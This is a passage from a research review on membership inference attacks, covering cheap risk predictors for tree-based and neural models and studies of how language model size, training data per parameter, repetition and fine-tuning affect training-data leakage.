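Predictors that need little compute are useful when an organisation has to check many models. This is the case, for example, in trusted research environments, which are secure facilities where researchers analyse confidential data and staff must check the results before anyone takes them out. Running LiRA on every candidate model would take a lot of compute. For a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, training 64 shadow models took Dodd and colleagues 53 hours on one graphics processor, whereas calculating the losses for the tail estimate took 17 seconds.

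Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, propose checking decision trees and combinations of trees in stages. These models classify a record through a series of yes-or-no questions. Before training, simple rules exclude settings that tend to produce risky models. Preen and Smith found that the ranking of settings by risk was consistent across data sets, although the level of risk also depended on the data. After training, quick checks of each model's structure identify further risky models, and only models that pass these checks are tested with a full attack.

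The structural checks adapt rules for publishing statistics. One requires a model to have at least ten more training records than parameters. Another requires a minimum number of training records to share each output, so that no output singles anyone out. A third flags models that give any class too low a probability, because near-certainty can reveal something about everyone in a group.

These checks rarely flag a safe tree-based model but miss many vulnerable ones. Failing a check can therefore be a reason not to release a model, but passing them all does not show that the model is safe. The checks may also be too coarse for neural networks. Even the smallest of the 44 CIFAR-10 networks in the stable-rank study has about 2.1 million parameters for 50,000 training records, so all of them would fail the parameter rule, and it could not distinguish those that leak a lot from those that leak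 little.

Weight measurements did better at this in the stable-rank study. Preen and Smith called a network high-risk if LiRA's TPR exceeded 1.5% at the strict rate, which is 15 times chance level. The next table shows the probability that each measure ranks a randomly chosen high-risk network above a randomly chosen lower-risk one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | Volkert |
|---|---|---|
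| Generalisation gap | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Stable rank | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Log α-norm | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Gap and log α-norm | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Stable rank is a poor choice for this task despite its strong correlation with AUC. On Volkert, it would usually rank the networks the wrong way round. Combining the gap with the log α-norm gives more consistent results, but an auditor relying on the combination would still make many mistakes.

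The last-layer score of Dorseuil and colleagues ranks individual training records, whereas a score for the whole model does not identify the people at risk. Scoring every record was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training LiRA's 200 shadow models. In a classifier of blood-cell images, the 5% of records with the highest scores included 90% of the 1% most vulnerable to LiRA. In a sentiment classifier that trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model, the top 5% included only 8% of the most vulnerable records, which was worse than ranking records by loss alone.

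Dorseuil and colleagues point out that removing the exposed records and retraining often makes other records vulnerable instead. They suggest using the scores to choose records for privacy tests or to give some records more protection during training.

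## Language models of different sizes

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers often train it for about one pass over the data, so most documents appear in training once. Such a model has almost no generalisation gap, so the large gaps seen in image classifiers cannot explain why one language model leaks more than another. The best evidence so far suggests that these models leak a little, and that the effect of size depends on whether the training set grows with the model.

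### How small the gap is after one pass

During a single pass, every document is new to the model. Training on a document slightly lowers the model's loss on it, and later updates partly reverse that reduction. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the reduction remained at the end. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the official training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. As a reference model, they used the developer's own run, which had the same data in the same order apart from the insertions.

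For each of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, a coin flip decided which document the model was trained on. A single exposure raised the log-probability of each token by 0.022 on average, compared with the held-out document. Because the choice was random, this is also the expected loss gap between members and non-members. The model therefore gives each correct token a probability only about 2% higher in a member than in a non-member.

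Even with this tiny gap, an attacker who compared the model with the reference achieved an AUC of 0.767. Attacks without a reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance. No real attacker would have such a perfect reference, but a reference model trained on the same data in a different order kept 92% of the AUC advantage over chance. The attack gives much weaker evidence about any one document. With the same threshold for every source, it found only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Detection improves quickly with repetition, and for arXiv papers the attack found most members once the model had seen them between four and eight times.

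### Why members and non-members must come from the same distribution

In the guessing game at the start, members and non-members come from the same population, so an attacker can't tell from a record alone which group it belongs to. Many tests on language models instead took members from before the model's training cut-off and non-members from after it. An attacker can then succeed by recognising newer topics, without learning anything about the training set.

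Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters barely beat random guessing in most settings. They traced earlier successes to other differences between the texts inside and outside the training set. They also pointed out that membership is not clear-cut for text, because a document outside the training set can share long passages with documents in it.

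*CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids the problem by using the order of training. It takes a checkpoint of Pythia, a family of open models, from shortly before the end of the first pass through the training data. Documents already used in training are members, and documents due later are non-members. Classifiers given only the text perform at chance, as expected if the two groups are alike. None of the tested attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attacks were therefore too weak to show whether model size affects leakage.

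Members and non-members need to match in subject as well as date. In the OLMo experiment, arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted gained 0.042 per token, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. The inserted papers gained only 0.023 more than their held-out partners. An attacker who compared arXiv members with non-members from another source could therefore mistake the effect of training on similar papers for evidence of membership.

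### Strong attacks on models of up to a billion parameters

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether membership inference had failed because the attacks were too weak or because the signal was. They ran LiRA, which tests each record against shadow models trained with and without it. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture on random subsets of C4, a large collection of web text, and used 128 shadow models per attack.

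In the first set of runs, each model made one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models had larger training sets. This ratio is commonly used to get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute.

| Parameters | Training examples | LiRA, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.68 |
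| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly constant leakage, because data and parameters grew in step. Instead, leakage rose, fell sharply at 489 million parameters, recovered and fell again. This pattern is weak evidence about the effect of size, because AUC also varied between models of the same size. In another experiment, a 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of only 0.573 after one pass over the same amount of data, about 0.11 lower than the model of that size in the table. Hayes and colleagues attributed this to a different learning rate and variation between runs. The difference is nearly as large as the fall between 302 and 489 million parameters. The table does show that a larger model need not leak more.

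In the second set of runs, every model trained on the same number of examples, about 8.3 million. Hayes and colleagues attacked 16 target models of each size, from 10 million to 1,018 million parameters. The share of members that LiRA found at a given false-positive rate now rose steadily with size, although results varied more between the larger models. With about 400 tokens per example, the smallest model trained on over 300 tokens per parameter and the largest on about three.

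The two sets of runs suggest that leakage depends more on the amount of data per parameter than on size alone. The gap between training and test loss could still be part of the explanation, because Hayes and colleagues do not compare the two losses at each size. A model trained on only three tokens per parameter could well develop a larger gap, even in one pass.

Repeating training data had a stronger and clearer effect. A 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its training set, and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, with the same total number of tokens. A 140-million-parameter model trained on about 500,000 examples had an AUC of 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three.

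However, a smaller training set did not always mean more leakage. When Hayes and colleagues trained the 140-million-parameter model for a single pass on sets of different sizes, AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million examples and was below 0.7 for very small and very large sets. With 50,000 examples, training takes only about 390 steps, probably too few for the model to learn much about any of them.

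AUC also doesn't show how unreliable individual membership decisions are. Hayes and colleagues retrained a 302-million-parameter model on the same data with different random seeds, and LiRA's decisions on many examples changed about as often as coin tosses would. In a separate test, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring examples were members, but detecting members did not make their text easy to recover. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of making the model reproduce even the most exposed one.

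### Capacity in bits per parameter

Tokens per parameter roughly measures the amount of training data relative to a model's storage capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues tried to measure that capacity directly.

1. Generate sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. The sequences have no pattern, so a model can only memorise them.
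2. Train a model on them and calculate how many bits it would take to encode the sequences using the model's predictions.
3. Subtract this from the original number of bits. The difference is what the model has stored.
4. Repeat with more sequences until the stored amount stops growing. This maximum is the model's capacity.

GPT-style models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At the usual 16-bit precision, the figure ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits depending on the model's shape. A model with one wide layer and 1.33 million parameters stored 3.83 million bits, and one with four narrower layers and 1.06 million stored almost as much, 3.75 million. Parameter count is therefore a good but imperfect guide to capacity, even within one family of models.

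Estimates of how much a model can memorise per parameter also vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar test to small Transformers that had to memorise random labels, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues treat their own estimate as a lower bound because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

They then trained models on real text and fitted a formula for the success of an attack that uses one loss threshold for all records. They measured success by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of members found. Coin-flip guessing scores 0.5 when the two groups are equally large. As printed, the formula divides capacity by dataset size, which would make the attack near-perfect on an infinite dataset, contrary to their results. The dataset sizes they calculated from it match the ratio the other way up:

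F1 = ½ × [1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (r − 33.14))].

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and r is the dataset's size in bits divided by the number of parameters. A 64-token sequence counts as about 1,000 bits.

For a model with 1.56 billion parameters trained on 18.9 million sequences, r is about 12, σ is 0.67 and the predicted F1 is 0.95. With 170.7 million sequences, r is about 110, σ falls to 0.07 and the predicted F1 is 0.55, little better than guessing. Morris and colleagues trained models of two sizes to check such predictions.

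| Parameters | Training sequences | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.980 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.657 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.534 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.959 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.711 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.546 |

The formula matches the overall pattern, although it is off by 9 points in one case. The table also shows the same contrast as the LiRA experiments. When the data grew in proportion to the parameters, a model more than twelve times as large had an F1 within about 5 points of the smaller one's. When the training sets were of similar size, the smaller model had an F1 of 0.534 with 13.6 million sequences, while the larger one had 0.959 with 18.9 million.

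None of these experiments holds the generalisation gap fixed. The capacity experiments trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences, about 500 passes over a set of 4 million, and the small text models followed the same set-up. A model with spare capacity that goes over a small dataset many times will also have a far lower loss on members than on non-members. The law predicts leakage from capacity and data, but it cannot show that capacity matters once the loss gap is known.

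It also describes a weak attack. At 20 tokens per parameter, r is about 310 at any model size, and the predicted F1 is 0.50. LiRA still reached AUCs of 0.55 to 0.70 on such models, because it adjusts for each record's difficulty. Morris and colleagues conclude that most modern models train on too much data for anyone to identify the average record reliably from its loss. Their example has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. The conclusion is convincing for simple loss attacks, but it does not cover unusual or repeated records, or an attacker with good reference models.

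### Gradients, hidden states and attention

In experiments with comparable members and non-members, attacks that use a pretrained language model's weights have not clearly outperformed attacks that use only its token losses, which reveal little. The weights may still reveal more, since the theorem that an attack needs only the loss depends on an assumption about training that may not hold for language models.

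*CheckMIABench* includes MoPe, an attack that adds random noise to a model's weights and measures how much the loss on a text rises. At a 1% false-positive rate, MoPe found 2.5 times as many members as guessing would on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. This advantage shrank on larger models, and the AUC was never significantly above chance.

Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Neural Breadcrumbs*. For each text, they compute features (2,085 for the billion-parameter Pythia) that summarise the model's hidden states, attention weights and layer-by-layer confidence. They then train a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, on the features of texts whose membership they know. They reason that a model processes familiar text more directly, with attention focused on fewer tokens and smaller changes from layer to layer.

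They tested this on a benchmark by Duan and colleagues that draws both groups from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. On the three sources below, the loss attack had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.54. The table gives the new attack's AUC.

| Source | Pythia 70M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B | Pythia 6.9B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
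| PubMed Central | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Hacker News | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The attack does as well on LLaMA-7B (last column) as on Pythia, although Meta trained LLaMA-7B on a different collection and the labels therefore do not describe its training set. This is a reason to doubt that the attack detects membership. The classifier has probably learned some other difference between the two groups of texts. Hidden states contain much information about what a text says, and a classifier with thousands of features could pick up differences too subtle for a loss threshold to detect.

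The benchmark could create such differences by excluding non-members that overlap too much with the training data. When Makhija and colleagues made this filter stricter, AUC on GitHub code rose from 0.67 to 0.81 for the smallest Pythia model. They take this to mean that distinctive text is easier to identify, but the stricter filter also makes members and non-members less alike. Running the same classifier on a model trained on none of the texts would help separate the two explanations.

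Gradients have a similar weakness. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) proposes a gradient-based test for whether a text was in the training data. It acknowledges that gradients also vary with the difficulty of a text, which makes the test transfer less well between datasets.

An attack can improve greatly by making better use of the model's outputs, without access to its weights. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, point out that the usual version of LiRA reduces a text to its total loss, ignoring how the losses of individual tokens vary together. Suppose the losses of two tokens rise and fall together from one shadow model to the next, and training on the text lowers only the first. The shared variation can hide this drop in the total loss, but subtracting one token's loss from the other's cancels that variation and makes the drop easier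 to detect.

Rossi and colleagues therefore replace LiRA's two bell curves with multivariate ones that include the correlations between tokens. A text of 128 tokens has more than 8,000 variances and covariances, far too many to estimate separately from a few shadow models, so they pull the estimates towards a simpler pattern and use the same ones for members and non-members. In one test, this version found up to 87.5 times as many members as the usual version at a 0.01% false-positive rate. They drew their typical test texts at random from held-out data and added a random subset to each training run, so members and non-members differ only by chance. A white-box attack that outperforms one based on the total loss may therefore succeed because of information that the token losses already contain.

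*From Representation to Readout* (2026) is consistent with the possibility that white-box attacks could outperform black-box ones. In controlled experiments, supervised fine-tuning changed both the membership information in a model's hidden states and the way its output stage used that information. This result alone doesn't establish whether an attacker could use the change in hidden states to guess membership correctly more often than a well-calibrated black-box attack.

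### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Fine-tuning makes language models much more like the image classifiers in earlier sections, because developers often make several passes over a small dataset. The attacker can also use the public model from before fine-tuning as a reference. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two models' losses over short stretches of text, so that averaging does not hide a few strongly memorised phrases. On fine-tuned Pythia models, the attack's AUC was about 0.51 at 160 million parameters and 0.835 at 2.8 billion. The AUC of a version that averages over the whole text rose only to 0.703. Larger models appear to leak more under both attacks, but the effect of size looks much bigger under the stronger one.

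*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of fine-tuning is clearest at tokens the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. When the model predicts a token correctly, the public model usually gives that token a high probability too, so comparing the two models reveals little. When it predicts wrongly, fine-tuning has still raised the probability of the correct token in members.

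Model size alone is a poor predictor of membership leakage across studies. An attack in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) had an AUC of 0.741 on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, lower than the window-based attack's AUC on a model about a third as large.

Some of the highest leakage figures come from robotics. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, and outputs a movement for a robot. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two such models, OpenVLA and π0-fast, on demonstrations of simulated tasks. They trained on half of the demonstrations in each of four datasets and kept the other half as non-members.

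The next table gives averages over the four datasets for attacks on a single step of a demonstration. The first attack uses the probability the model gives to the demonstrated action. The second needs only the model's chosen action and measures its distance from the demonstrated action.

| Model | Attack | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Probability | 0.809 | 5.2% |
| OpenVLA | Action error | 0.923 | 58.3% |
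| π0-fast | Probability | 1.000 | 95.4% |
| π0-fast | Action error | 0.973 | 28.9% |

On OpenVLA, the AUC of the action-error attack ranged from 0.906 to 0.944 across the datasets. This is far above any AUC LiRA achieved on language models after one pass, even though the attacker sees no probabilities and trains no shadow models. Peng and colleagues explain that developers fine-tune these models for many passes on small datasets, and that an action is a short list of numbers that training pushes directly towards the demonstrated values. Steps from one demonstration are also similar, and the model trained on all or none of them, so training on neighbouring steps makes each step easier to attack.

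With whole demonstrations, the attacker does not need to know the correct actions. On OpenVLA, measuring only how smoothly the model's movements followed one another gave an average AUC of 0.999.

Peng and colleagues do not report generalisation gaps, and they used each model's official training settings, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of architecture. It does show that a ranking can depend on the attack. When the attack uses probability, π0-fast leaks far more than OpenVLA. When it uses action error, π0-fast still has the higher AUC, but at the strict false-positive rate the attacker finds twice as many members in OpenVLA as in π0-fast.
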